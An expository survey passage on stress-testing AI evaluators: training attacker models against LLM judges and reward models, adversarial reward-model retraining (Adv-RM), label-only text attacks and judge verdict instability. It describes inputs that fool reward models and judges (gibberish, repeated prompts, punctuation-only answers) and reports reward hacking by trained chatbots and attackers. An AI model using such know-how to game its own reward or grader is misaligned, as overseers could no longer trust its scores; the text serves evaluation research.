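Training still takes far more queries than a small search. Each training run in Tava (2026), *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used 36,864 attacks, enough for almost 1,500 searches of 25 queries. At the high end, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe an OpenAI attacker whose training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind the company's recent production models. Training makes sense for a developer who will test an evaluator repeatedly, but less so for an outsider who needs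 a few dozen failures from a commercial judge.

### The group-relative advantage

A raw reward is hard to interpret, because a mark of 8 may be excellent for one question and ordinary for another. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) deals with this by having the attacker make several attempts at the same task and comparing them with one another. The advantage of attempt i is

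A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ

where r_i is its reward, r̄ is the average reward in the group and σ is the standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The table shows the advantages in a group of 12 when a success earns 1 and a failure earns 0.

| Successes out of 12 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
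| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 3.32 | −0.30 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 11 | 0.30 | −3.32 |
| 12 | 0 | – |

A lone success gets a large advantage, so the attacker can learn a good deal from it. But if all the rewards are the same, every r_i equals r̄ and the attacker learns nothing from the group. The formula then gives 0/0, and *SCOPE-RL* (2026) notes that standard programs set the advantage to 0. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) show in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that the reward's contribution to the gradient is then exactly zero. The searcher has used 12 queries without improving the attacker.

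This happens often when successes are rare. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of G attempts contains no success with probability (1 − p)^G. With a 1 per cent success rate and 12 attempts, that is 0.99¹², or about 89 per cent. So if 1,200 attempts are split into 100 groups, only about 11 groups are useful for training. Larger groups don't solve the problem. With 24 attempts per group, 79 per cent of groups contain no success, but the same 1,200 attempts make only 50 groups, so about 11 are still useful.

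Tava's runs used groups of 16 and began with a success rate of about 4 per cent. If every request had been equally hard, about half the groups would have contained a success, but only 39 per cent gave a learning signal, probably because successes were concentrated on the easier requests. By the end, the success rate had risen to 40 per cent, and 89 per cent of groups gave a signal. Signal is therefore scarcest at the start, and most remedies aim to get the attacker through that stage.

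### Learning from failed attempts

One remedy is a graded reward, which can rank failed attempts by how close they came to succeeding. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained an attacker using only the scores of Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model that turned out to favour triple spacing. A fixed substitution turns the attacker's words into gibberish before the reward model scores them. An attempt succeeds if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

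Before training, 1.125 per cent of attempts succeeded. At that rate, about 91 per cent of groups of eight attempts would have contained no success, so a pass-or-fail reward would have provided no training signal for them. But a reward model's fractional scores rarely tie, so they could be used to rank the failed attempts in almost every group. By the end of training, all 800 test attempts succeeded, with an average score of 43.78 against 17.48 for GPT-5. Random gibberish never succeeded, so the reward model doesn't overrate everything unfamiliar. An LLM judge that gives whole-number scores would help less, because there is no training signal when all eight attempts get the same score.

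If the evaluator returns only pass or fail, the searcher can change the advantage formula instead. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every success an advantage of +1 and every failure −1, regardless of the rest of the group. A group of failures then makes the model less likely to repeat the inputs it tried. The paper proves that, on average, this raises the chance of at least one success in a group, but a group of failures still doesn't show which inputs would succeed.

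Easier goals can also provide the first successes. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trains an attacker against easier targets first, after which it can occasionally succeed against the next target. Cai and colleagues did something similar with maths problems. They gave a model up to 256 attempts at each problem to find the limit of its ability, showed it worked solutions to 20 problems near that limit, and kept enough solvable problems in the training set to provide a training signal. The share of test problems that the models could solve within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, whereas it fell by 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning.

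Ordinary training mostly made the models more reliable at problems they could already solve. If the same is true of attackers, a trained attacker will mainly produce failures that the original model could have found with enough attempts. Someone may have to supply examples for it to find other kinds of failures.

### An attacker for goals it hasn't seen

*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward with three levels. An output gets −0.2 if the program can't extract an attack from it, 0 if the attack fails, and 1 if the attack succeeds. If one of five attempts is badly formatted and the other four fail, the badly formatted one gets an advantage of −2 and the others get 0.5. The attacker therefore learns to use the right format even though no attack succeeded. Once every attempt has the right format, the attacker again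 learns nothing from a group of failures.

One attacker, an 8-billion-parameter model, was trained against chatbots rather than evaluators, but the training works in the same way. For each goal, such as making a chatbot produce insults, a large language model writes specific examples, ways of disguising the request and five yes/no questions for checking the reply. The attacker writes attacks from this material, and an LLM judge uses the questions to decide whether the attacks worked. A tester can therefore describe a new goal in words and use the attacker without retraining it.

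Most of the training goals involved offensive language. The goals held back for testing involved code, such as malware or programs that import nonexistent packages.

| Goals | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
| Seen in training | 33.9% | 85% |
| Unseen | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training clearly helped on the unseen goals, but much less than on the training goals. A version trained against a different chatbot did better on them, at 37.8 per cent on the unseen goals. However, the researchers had selected the first version by its results on validation prompts for the training goals, and a tester with a new goal would have to choose the same way. For some unseen goals, success peaked early in training, which suggests that the attacker later overfitted to the training goals.

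The figures for unseen goals are also rough. They come from a single run scored by fixed rules instead of an LLM judge. On some goals, both the trained and the untrained model scored 0 because the generated descriptions no longer matched what the rules checked. The malware rule accepts almost any code but misses some programming languages, so it produces both false positives and false negatives.

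An earlier version of the project used that kind of rule as the reward. The attacker learned to write prompts requesting a vaguely described script, which received full reward because the reply contained code. A faulty check does more harm here than in an ordinary search, because training makes the attacker produce the same false positive more and more often. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (Liu, Kemik and colleagues, 2026) describes similar errors in tests of guardrails for financial services.

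### Adv-RM and the second opinion

Adv-RM, from researchers at NVIDIA and Georgia Tech, uses a second reward model as the reference, so that the attacker can't earn its reward just by writing good answers. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, define the attacker's reward for an answer to prompt x as

R₁ − λR₂ if R₁ > T(x), and R₁ − C otherwise.

R₁ is the target model's score and R₂ is the second model's, both scaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1. T(x) is the target's average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt. The constant C is large enough that an answer the target scores below T(x) always earns less than one it scores above T(x). The attacker therefore has to get a good score from the target first, and can then earn more by getting a bad score from the second model.

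The weight λ matters because two models can disagree about a good answer. Suppose the target gives one answer a 3 and the second model gives it a 1, while another answer gets 0.5 and −1.5. The models differ by 2 points on both, but the first answer is probably good and the second probably isn't. With λ = 10, the first answer earns −7 and the second answer earns 15.5. The researchers tried values of 8, 10 and 12.

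A filter then keeps only the answers that score above T(x) and have a value of R₁ − λR₂ at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for ordinary answers. Such extreme disagreement was a fairly good sign of low quality. The correlation between disagreement and a trusted quality score was −0.70 among the attacker's answers but only −0.05 among ordinary answers, so mild disagreement barely predicts quality.

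The researchers first tested the method in an artificial setting. A large reward model labelled the training data for the smaller target model, and they treated the large model's scores as the truth. Under the standard test, an attack succeeds if the target scores one answer higher and the large model scores the other higher. That can happen by chance when the two answers are nearly equal. The strict test requires the target to score the answer above average while the large model scores it at least 1.96 standard deviations below average, roughly the bottom 2.5 per cent.

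| Method | Standard test | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| Replacing words with synonyms (TextFooler) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Rewriting in another style (StyleAdv) | 0% | 0% |
| Training a chatbot on the target for too long | 7.6% | 1.3% |

These figures come from new prompts. On the training prompts, Adv-RM passed the strict test 93 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 73 per cent without the filter, to 16 per cent with equal weights on the two models, and to 0 per cent without the threshold.

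The comparison with synonym replacement is somewhat unfair. Synonyms should leave the quality of an answer almost unchanged, so they are unlikely to turn an ordinary answer into a terrible one, which the strict test requires. The zero result shows that word substitution is the wrong method for finding this kind of failure, even with many more attempts per prompt than Adv-RM had, but it doesn't show that the reward model is immune to changes of wording.

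Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that did well on a standard benchmark. People and two language models compared the attacker's answers with alternatives that the target reward model scored lower. The table shows how often the people and each language model judged the target's preference wrong.

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
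| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The paper describes these as success rates above 80 per cent, which slightly overstates the last one. Each human figure is based on about 50 comparisons. By the same standard, synonym replacement succeeded 13 to 20 per cent of the time. The 24 per cent in the middle row is a reason for caution about using a language model as the reference. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may also fool these judges, and Llama 405B may share some errors with the target in that row because both belong to the same model family.

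Each reward model had a different weakness. The first gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, the second to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Attacks on one model worked weakly, if at all, on the others. An attacker trained on an open reward model may therefore be little use against a different one, even though Alazraki and colleagues' instructions worked on several judges.

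### Retraining on the failures

The failures can also serve as training data. For each one, Bukharin and colleagues choose an ordinary answer to the same prompt, one that the target scores above average, and label it as better than the attacker's answer. No person checks the label, so its accuracy depends on the filter. They add about 1,000 of these labeled pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch, and train a new attacker against it.

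After two such rounds, the attack no longer succeeded. Chatbots trained with the retrained reward model kept improving for up to three times as many steps as with an ordinary reward model before reward hacking set in, where the score rises while the answers get worse. The best chatbot was only slightly better than before, so the main benefit was more stable training. The reward model's score on a standard benchmark barely changed, from 83.3 to 84.0, which shows that such a benchmark is a poor measure of this kind of weakness. The process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

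New attackers trained with the same reward were "no longer successful" against the retrained models, but those models may still have failures that this attack misses. Adv-RM can't find answers that both of its reward models overrate, and its attacker writes mostly ordinary language. Zhang and colleagues' attacker searches through scrambled text, but they did not test it on models retrained with Adv-RM, so nobody knows whether the retraining would help against it.

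Later work supports the general approach. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) combined several kinds of adversarial training. Chatbots trained on the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an LLM judge preferred their answers. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) trains a generator together with a reward model that scores each step of a solution. The generator learns to turn correct steps into wrong ones that the reward model still accepts, while the reward model learns to catch them.

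Bukharin and colleagues found that adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the resulting chatbots worse. They suspect that the attacker's answers were too similar, so the reward model overfitted to them.

### Collapse onto one kind of failure

Reinforcement learning tends to make an attacker's inputs similar. Suppose one kind of failure input succeeds 60 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. An attacker that maximises its average reward should write only the first kind. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) instead trains the attacker to write each input with a probability proportional to its reward. Here, that would give about 55 per cent of the first kind and 45 per cent of the second.

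Tava measured how ordinary training changes the diversity of attacks on a small chatbot. Spread is the average distance between the embeddings of eight attacks on the same request, expressed as a percentage of the untrained attacker's average. After 24 updates, the spread had fallen to 63, 61 and 63 per cent in the three runs, while the success rate of the first attack had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two runs the spread first grew, in one case to 166 per cent, so a tester who checked only the first few updates would have concluded that training increases diversity.

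Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, tested whether the attacks in these runs narrowed because the chatbot was learning to resist them, leaving fewer kinds that worked. When the chatbot was kept fixed, the attacks narrowed even sooner. After 12 updates their spread was 50 per cent of the original, compared with 89 per cent when the chatbot was also learning. This matters for testing evaluators, which normally stay fixed during the search. Attacks that resembled earlier successes were also 10 to 15 points more likely to succeed, so rewarding success alone steadily favours similar attacks. Tava ran each condition only once and doesn't claim to have identified a single cause.

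A diversity reward encourages the attacker to write inputs that differ from others. Quality-diversity search reserves a place for each kind of failure, but here the rewards for novelty and success adjust the same model weights and can conflict. Padmakumar and colleagues rewarded the attacker for differing from attacks the untrained model had written. In one setting, this improved diversity and success on unseen goals, with slightly worse results on familiar ones. In another, training collapsed and the attacker rarely succeeded. The researchers gave the two rewards equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other combinations.

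Because that reward compares new attacks with a fixed set of old ones, an attacker could also exploit it by writing a single new kind of attack over and over. Comparing the new attacks with one another would prevent exact repetition but not superficial variation. *PIPETTE* (2026), which trains attackers against AI agents, found that the attackers could satisfy diversity rewards by rewording a few strategies. It therefore rewards attacks that use strategies missing from a list that it updates during training.

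*PIPETTE* also standardises each reward separately within the group before adding them. Suppose success varies between 0 and 1 in a group, while novelty varies only between 0.60 and 0.64. If the program added the two directly, novelty would hardly affect the advantages. After separate standardisation, both have the same spread, and the chosen weights determine how much each counts. In a group where every attempt fails, novelty is the only reward that varies. That could help an attacker that is stuck on one approach, but if it goes on for long, the attacker learns to write unusual inputs that the evaluator handles correctly.

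## Searching when the evaluator answers only yes or no

An attacker model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, and other search methods have the same problem when an evaluator returns only pass or fail. Suppose a judge internally rates answers from 0 to 100 and returns "pass" for ratings of 50 or more. An edit that raises a bad answer's rating from 20 to 35 gets it halfway to an undeserved pass, but the searcher sees "fail" both before and after the edit, because the search objective changes only when the rating crosses 50.

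Searching takes many more queries when the evaluator answers only yes or no. Suppose a searcher has 20 possible edits, and the bad answer passes only when it contains three particular ones. If the searcher could see a rating, and only those three edits raised it, trying each edit once would find them all in 20 queries. With only yes-or-no answers, each edit fails on its own and so does every pair, so a searcher who builds up from small changes has to try sets of three. There are 1,140 of these, and finding the right one takes about 570 queries on average.

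### The flag problem in software testing

Software testers faced flat objectives long before anyone used language models as judges. In search-based software testing, a program looks for inputs that make code take a particular branch, such as one that runs only if x equals y + 10. Testers guide the search with a branch distance, here |x − (y + 10)|, which shrinks as the input gets closer to satisfying the condition and reaches zero when it does.

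Some conditions give no number to show how close an input came to meeting them. *Advanced White-Box Heuristics for Search-Based Fuzzing of REST APIs* (Arcuri, Zhang and Galeotti, 2023) gives the example of code that checks whether a text equals "Hello". The check returns only true or false, so "ello" and "foo" get the same result even though "ello" is closer. Testers call this the flag problem because programmers call a true-or-false variable a flag.

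The remedy is a testability transformation, which rewrites the code so that it gives the search more information. For example, the rewritten code can measure edit distance, the number of characters that must be inserted, deleted or changed to turn one text into another. "ello" is one edit away from "Hello", and "foo" is four away. Arcuri and colleagues' tool automatically replaces a number of common functions with versions that use such measures. These return the same true or false as the originals but also record how close the input came.

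Seeing the code doesn't remove every plateau. In *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025) took random walks of 1,000 small changes through tests of 23 web services, with branch distances available. On average, the longest stretch without a change in fitness took up 82 per cent of the walk. The figure was 98 per cent for hard-to-reach branches and 65 per cent for easy ones. Most plateaus came from flags and checks for missing values. Branches whose fitness went up and down a lot were easier to reach, so a bumpy objective seems to hinder the search less than a flat one.

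*SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) instead detects flat regions, where fitness barely changes, and compresses them so that a hill climber can cross them with an ordinary step. The climber still has no information about which direction to move. In a search over text, larger edits would have a similar effect.

The owner of an evaluator can use the same ideas. In the name-and-email pipeline described earlier, the owner could replace the exact match on the email with edit distance during the search, then test the inputs it finds on the original pipeline. If the evaluator is an LLM judge with open weights, the owner can compute a graded score behind the label. *AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) reports that a judge's yes-or-no verdict reduces to a linear readout, a weighted sum of the model's internal values. An outsider sees only the labels and has to estimate from them which changes bring an input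 closer to a different verdict.

### Measuring the distance to the boundary

Early label-only methods came from work on image classifiers. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, starts with an image altered so heavily that the classifier mislabels it. It then takes random steps that bring the image closer to the original, and rejects any step that restores the correct label.

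Cheng, Le and colleagues (2018), in *Query-Efficient Hard-label Black-box Attack*, replaced the random walk with a quantity that has a slope. For an original input x₀ with label y₀, and a direction of change θ, they define

g(θ) = the smallest λ > 0 for which f( x₀ + λθ/‖θ‖ ) ≠ y₀

where f(x) is the label the classifier gives to x. This is the distance from the original to the decision boundary, the place where the label changes, in the direction θ. The label jumps, but the distance usually changes only slightly when the direction does. The search then minimises the distance.

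1. Move away from the original in the direction θ, in equal steps, until the label changes.
2. Query the midpoint between the last unchanged point and the first changed one, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat. Ten queries narrow the interval by a factor of 1,024.
3. Nudge θ in a random direction u by a small amount β and measure the distance again. The slope estimate is u × (g(θ + βu) − g(θ))/β, averaged over 20 random nudges.
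4. Move θ in the direction that shortens the distance, and return to step 3.

One round of steps 3 and 4 needs the distance for θ and for 20 nudges, so at ten queries per distance it takes at least 210 queries. The total query counts were therefore large, though smaller than the Boundary Attack's. In this table, a smaller distance means a less visible change to the image.

| Images | Boundary Attack: queries | Distance | Cheng and colleagues: queries | Distance |
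|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 143,357 | 1.11 | 51,683 | 1.05 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 220,144 | 0.150 | 133,662 | 0.145 |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 260,797 | 3.77 | 237,342 | 3.11 |

The method also worked on a classifier made of decision trees, for which even the owner can't compute a gradient. It used up to 30,000 queries.

A searcher can avoid most of these queries by training a substitute model on the evaluator's labels and attacking the substitute. *A Review of Adversarial Attack and Defense for Classification Methods* (2021) treats this as a separate family of label-only methods. But Cheng and colleagues cite findings that such attacks usually need larger changes to the input and succeed less often.

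### Restoring words while the label holds

Binary search works on images because there is always an image halfway between two others. Text has no halfway point between "good" and "poor", so label-only searches on text measure distance in other ways. In *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting*, Maheshwary, Maheshwary and Pudi (2020) describe what they believe to be the first such search.

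The program replaces random words with near-synonyms until the label changes or it has replaced 30 per cent of the words. If the label has changed, the program puts original words back as long as the label stays wrong. A genetic algorithm then improves the result, using similarity to the original text as its measure of fitness. A separate model calculates the similarity, so the algorithm can compare candidates' fitness without querying the classifier. It uses the classifier only to reject candidates that get the correct label again.

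Starting from an answer that already passes would also solve the example of the 20 edits. The searcher applies all 20 at once, and the answer passes. The searcher then undoes the edits one at a time, restoring any whose removal makes the answer fail. After 21 queries, only the three necessary edits remain.

That works because each of the three is necessary. In other cases, the order in which the search restores words affects the result. Suppose a text gets the wrong label if word A has changed, or if words B and C both have. A search that restores A first must keep both B and C changed, but one that restores B first can also restore C, leaving only A changed.

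Maheshwary and colleagues rank the words once and restore them in that order. *HQA-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recalculates the ranking after every restoration, then looks for closer synonyms for the words it can't restore. Under the same query limit, it produced texts closer to the originals than earlier methods did, including on commercial text classifiers from Google and Alibaba. Returning only a label has also not been enough to stop people from searching deployed safety classifiers for failures.

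A better ranking by similarity still doesn't show which combinations of words affect the classifier's answer. *LBA* (Guo, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) keeps every changed position open to further changes. At each step, it picks one of these positions at random, tries another synonym there, and estimates how promising the new text is before querying the classifier. The estimate combines fluency and similarity with a count of how often changes at that position have produced the wrong label. It occasionally queries unpromising texts too, so the search can recover from a poor early choice.

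The count is a rough substitute for the missing slope. In a test on short film reviews, adding the count raised the share of queried texts that got the wrong label from 21.8 to 28.8 per cent. The next table compares the share of words changed with that of the best earlier label-only method in each case. BERT is an older language model often used as a classifier.

| Texts | Classifier | Queries | Best earlier method | LBA |
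|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | BERT | 50 | 21.6% | 14.0% |
| Short film reviews | BERT | 150 | 14.4% | 12.1% |
| Long film reviews | BERT | 400 | 14.1% | 4.2% |
| Long film reviews | BERT | 1,000 | 8.8% | 3.7% |
| Short film reviews | GPT-4o-mini | 50 | 31.8% | 19.8% |

Success rates can be misleading when comparing these methods. With 50 queries per short review, the label-only methods all fooled BERT 91 per cent of the time because they share the same starting procedure. TextFooler, which uses confidence scores, succeeded only 14 per cent of the time. It starts from the original text and must find a change that flips the label, whereas a label-only search starts from a text that already fools BERT and uses its queries to make the change smaller.

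A text that has changed a lot may also deserve its new label. Ten volunteers labelled 50 altered reviews from each method. For LBA, they gave the original label 70.4 per cent of the time on short reviews and 90.6 per cent on long ones. For the 2020 method, the figures were 62.8 and 64.4 per cent. The volunteers didn't label the unaltered reviews, but in a similar test on short reviews, GPT-4o gave the correct label to 91.5 per cent of the originals and 66.2 per cent of LBA's versions. The edits therefore probably account for most of the disagreement, and many of the apparent failures found with short reviews are false.

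### Label-only tests of LLM judges

These experiments used language models as classifiers of news and reviews. To apply the idea to a judge that passes or fails solutions, a tester could start with a correct solution that passes and remove necessary steps as long as it still passes. The tester already knows the correct verdict for each shortened version, since a solution missing a necessary step should fail. If the tester can order 1,000 versions from complete to empty and the verdict changes only once, a binary search will find the change in ten queries.

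*AdaT²* (2026) searches for boundaries in conversational agents, chatbots that carry out tasks for users. It starts from a stated rule, such as what the agent must do under a certain condition. It then changes one factor of a test, such as a value in the user's request, and the new test may fall on either side of the rule's boundary. It doesn't verify the expected behaviour in each new test, so the tester still has to check that the tests are valid.

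Other label-only tests try fixed attacks instead of looking for a boundary. If the first attempt succeeds, the lack of a graded score doesn't matter. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) submitted ten fixed, nearly empty answers to a range of judges. GPT-4o wrongly accepted answers consisting only of punctuation up to 35 per cent of the time. A model built for checking answers accepted a single blank space for 66.8 per cent of the questions in one maths set. Li and colleagues compared 15 attacks on judges and found that some fixed approaches, such as adding fake reasoning, succeeded consistently across tasks and models.

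A searcher without a good first guess can submit a large number of varied answers, which is how Best-of-N produced so many false positives in *A Coin Flip for Safety*. False positives spoil a measurement of a chatbot's safety, but someone testing the judge wants to find them. The method is slow if they are rare. For an even chance of finding one in 25 independent tries, the judge must be wrong about at least 2.7 per cent of the candidates.

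### Asking for a confidence level

If the evaluator is a language model that follows the tester's instructions, the tester can ask it to state its confidence. In *Confidence Elicitation*, Formento, Foo and Ng (2025) prompted the model twice for each text, once for several guesses at the label (20 in two of the three tasks) and once for its confidence in each guess, from "lowest" to "highest". Their program converted the replies into points and calculated each label's share of the total. It then replaced words one at a time and kept the replacements that lowered the correct label's share.

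In one film review, the wrong label's share rose from 0.13 to 0.33 after the first replacement and to 0.78 after the second. The label changed only after the second replacement, so a label-only search would not have detected any benefit from the first.

On short film reviews, the method fooled Llama 3 8B 19.7 per cent of the time, compared with 9.7 per cent for the best competing label-only method. Its successful attacks took an average of 26 queries, compared with 83 for the competing method. It succeeded most often, at 45.7 per cent, on yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning, even though the model's confidence on these questions was a poor guide to whether it was right. But the model answered only 60 per cent of them correctly before the attack, so many of its correct answers may have been close to guesses and easy to change.

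A commercial judge with a fixed pass-or-fail output can't be asked for a confidence level. Asking other evaluators for one changes their prompt, so any failure found this way also needs checking under the original prompt.

### Estimating a probability by repetition

An evaluator that samples its answer may accept an input on one run and reject it on the next. This inconsistency makes searching harder, but it can also show whether an edit brought the input closer to acceptance. For example, an edit might raise a bad answer's acceptance rate from 10 to 12 per cent, even though the usual verdict is still "fail". Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) note in *PopSkipJump* that repeating a query can reveal these probabilities to any desired precision.

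The precision is expensive. To tell two acceptance rates p₁ and p₂ apart, the number of queries for each input is roughly

n = 7.85 × ( p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ) / (p₁ − p₂)²

The constant 7.85 corresponds to a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one (the power). For rates of 10 and 12 per cent, n is 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1056)/0.0004, or about 3,800.

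| Rate before the edit | Rate after the edit | Queries for each input |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12% | about 3,800 |
| 10% | 15% | about 680 |
| 10% | 20% | about 200 |
| 10% | 30% | about 60 |
| 10% | 50% | about 17 |

Even the last comparison needs 34 queries across both inputs, more than BITE's budget of 25. A search doesn't need this much certainty in every comparison, because it can reverse a wrong step later, but repeating queries is still practical mainly for finding large jumps.

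It also helps only if the randomness depends on the input. If a faulty connection reverses 5 per cent of all verdicts, every clearly bad answer has an acceptance rate of 5 per cent, and repeating the queries reveals no slope. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues separate the two kinds of randomness with the formula

p(x) = ε + (1 − 2ε) σ( s(x − z) )

where x is a position on the line between two inputs, p(x) is the probability of a given label there, and σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The boundary is at z, and s sets how sharply the probability changes near it. Noise that is the same everywhere goes into ε.

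Noise of that kind makes an ordinary distance search much less reliable. Binary search discards half of the remaining line after each answer, so one wrong label can permanently send it to the wrong place. If 1 label in 20 is wrong, ten steps are all correct only about 60 per cent of the time.

PopSkipJump continually estimates z, s and ε and queries the point it expects to be most informative about them. On images of digits with 5 per cent of labels changed at random, its typical final distance from the original was 0.006, the same as without noise. The standard method's distance rose from 0.006 to 0.022. Repeating every query three times and taking the majority reduced the standard method's distance to 0.007, but took more than twice as many queries as PopSkipJump. With 10 per cent of labels changed, the majority vote reached only 0.013, while PopSkipJump still reached 0.006.

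The tester must also decide how often an input has to fool the evaluator to count as a failure. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, a 2023 study of randomised defences, requires the input to fool the model in most runs. By that standard, a bad answer that the evaluator accepts 12 per cent of the time isn't a failure, though it may be a useful step towards one.

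### Coarse scales and ties

A judge with nine possible marks can behave much like one with two. Suppose it gives 45 per cent of answers a 7 and another 45 per cent an 8. Two answers chosen at random then tie at least 40 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent if all nine marks were equally common. An answer and a lightly edited version of it will tie far more often. For most edits, the mark therefore shows only whether the answer gets an 8, which is a yes-or-no result.

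If the judge samples its marks, averaging them restores some detail but takes roughly as many queries as before. When the judge uses only 7s and 8s, telling an average of 7.3 from 7.5 takes about 90 marks for each answer.

A tester who controls the judge's prompt can ask for a score on a finer scale instead of a yes or no. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six LLM judges and twelve graduate students score the same 150 items on three scales. Overall agreement between the judges' average and the students' average was 0.853 on a scale of 0 to 5, 0.805 on 0 to 10 and 0.840 on 0 to 100 (1 is perfect agreement). But for open-ended chatbot answers, 0 to 10 gave the best agreement, and two of the six judges did best with 0 to 100.

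All the raters could give fractional scores, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the study tests the effect of the scale's range. It doesn't show how accurate judges are when they can give only six different marks, or how often those marks tie.

Its other finding, which matters more for a search, is that the same judge often scored the same answer differently on different scales, even after conversion to a common range. A judge's agreement with itself across the three scales averaged 0.95 for recognising toxic text but 0.74 for open-ended chatbot answers, and for one small model, Mistral 7B, it was only 0.48 on the chatbot answers. Some of this disagreement is probably chance, because the judges sampled their scores. But a tester who moves to a scale of 0 to 100 to break ties may be searching a somewhat different evaluator, and should resubmit any inputs the search finds on the original scale.

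A tester can also build a scale using a judge that only compares two answers. The tester ranks 15 reference answers from worst to best, then uses binary search to find where a new answer belongs, which takes four comparisons. This relies on the judge's preferences being consistent. The grading-scale study cites earlier work in which leading judges had inconsistent preferences in about a quarter of difficult cases, so an answer's place on the scale may depend on which comparisons the search makes.

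## When the same input gets different verdicts

Randomness in an evaluator's answers can help a searcher estimate how close an input is to a different verdict. It also produces false finds, because a search keeps whatever scored best, and a candidate can score well by luck.

The flip rate measures how often verdicts change. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, submits each input R times and counts the pairs of runs that disagree. If a of the runs return one verdict and the rest return another, the flip rate for that input is

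a(R − a) / ( R(R − 1)/2 )

The flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that give different verdicts. Ten runs make 45 pairs, so a single dissenting verdict gives a flip rate of 9/45, or 20 per cent, and an even split gives 25/45, or 56 per cent. The flip rate measures inconsistency, not error. An evaluator that accepts a bad answer every time has a flip rate of zero on that answer, while one that accepts it 5 per cent of the time has an expected flip rate of 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5 per cent.

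### Sampling temperature

Temperature controls how randomly a language model picks its words. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested two judges at temperature 1 on 29 questions. Their average flip rates were near 14 per cent, but each judge exceeded 20 per cent on eight questions. On one reasoning question, a judge's flip rate was about what a coin toss would give, at 56 per cent.

At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely word. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) cites earlier work in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 per cent of the time at temperature 0, but as little as 70 per cent at temperature 1.

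Turning sampling off doesn't make the verdicts more accurate. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight judges three times each. Even the most stable, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3 per cent of chatbot comparisons. They also compared accuracy with and without sampling on another task, deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source.

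| Judge | One sampled run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

A majority vote raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points but tripled the cost. Turning off sampling made the judges more predictable, but they were only about as accurate as in a single sampled run.

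### Numerical differences on shared servers

On commercial servers, an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same input even at temperature 0, the setting that should remove all randomness. Computers round the result of every addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on which other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. If two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the judge picks, and the rest of its reasoning may then change too. Some models also process each word with only a few of their components, and other requests can affect which ones.

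Ayyagari considers these the likely causes but didn't test them. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) cites a study that found no variation in the verdicts of open-weight judges running locally at temperature 0, which fits this explanation.

Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0, all through the same cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, and the answers never changed between runs. The table shows the average flip rates on two standard sets of questions.

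| Judge | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

On each set, the least stable judge changed its verdict about 40 times as often as the most stable. The platform may sometimes have returned a stored answer instead of running the judge again, in which case the true rates are higher. Stored answers could also explain part of the gap between judges.

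The instability is uneven across inputs. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed its verdict at least once on only 12.5 per cent of the Arena-Hard comparisons, but on those, two runs disagreed roughly 40 per cent of the time. A tester therefore can't use a judge's average flip rate to decide whether the verdict on a particular input found by the search is stable.

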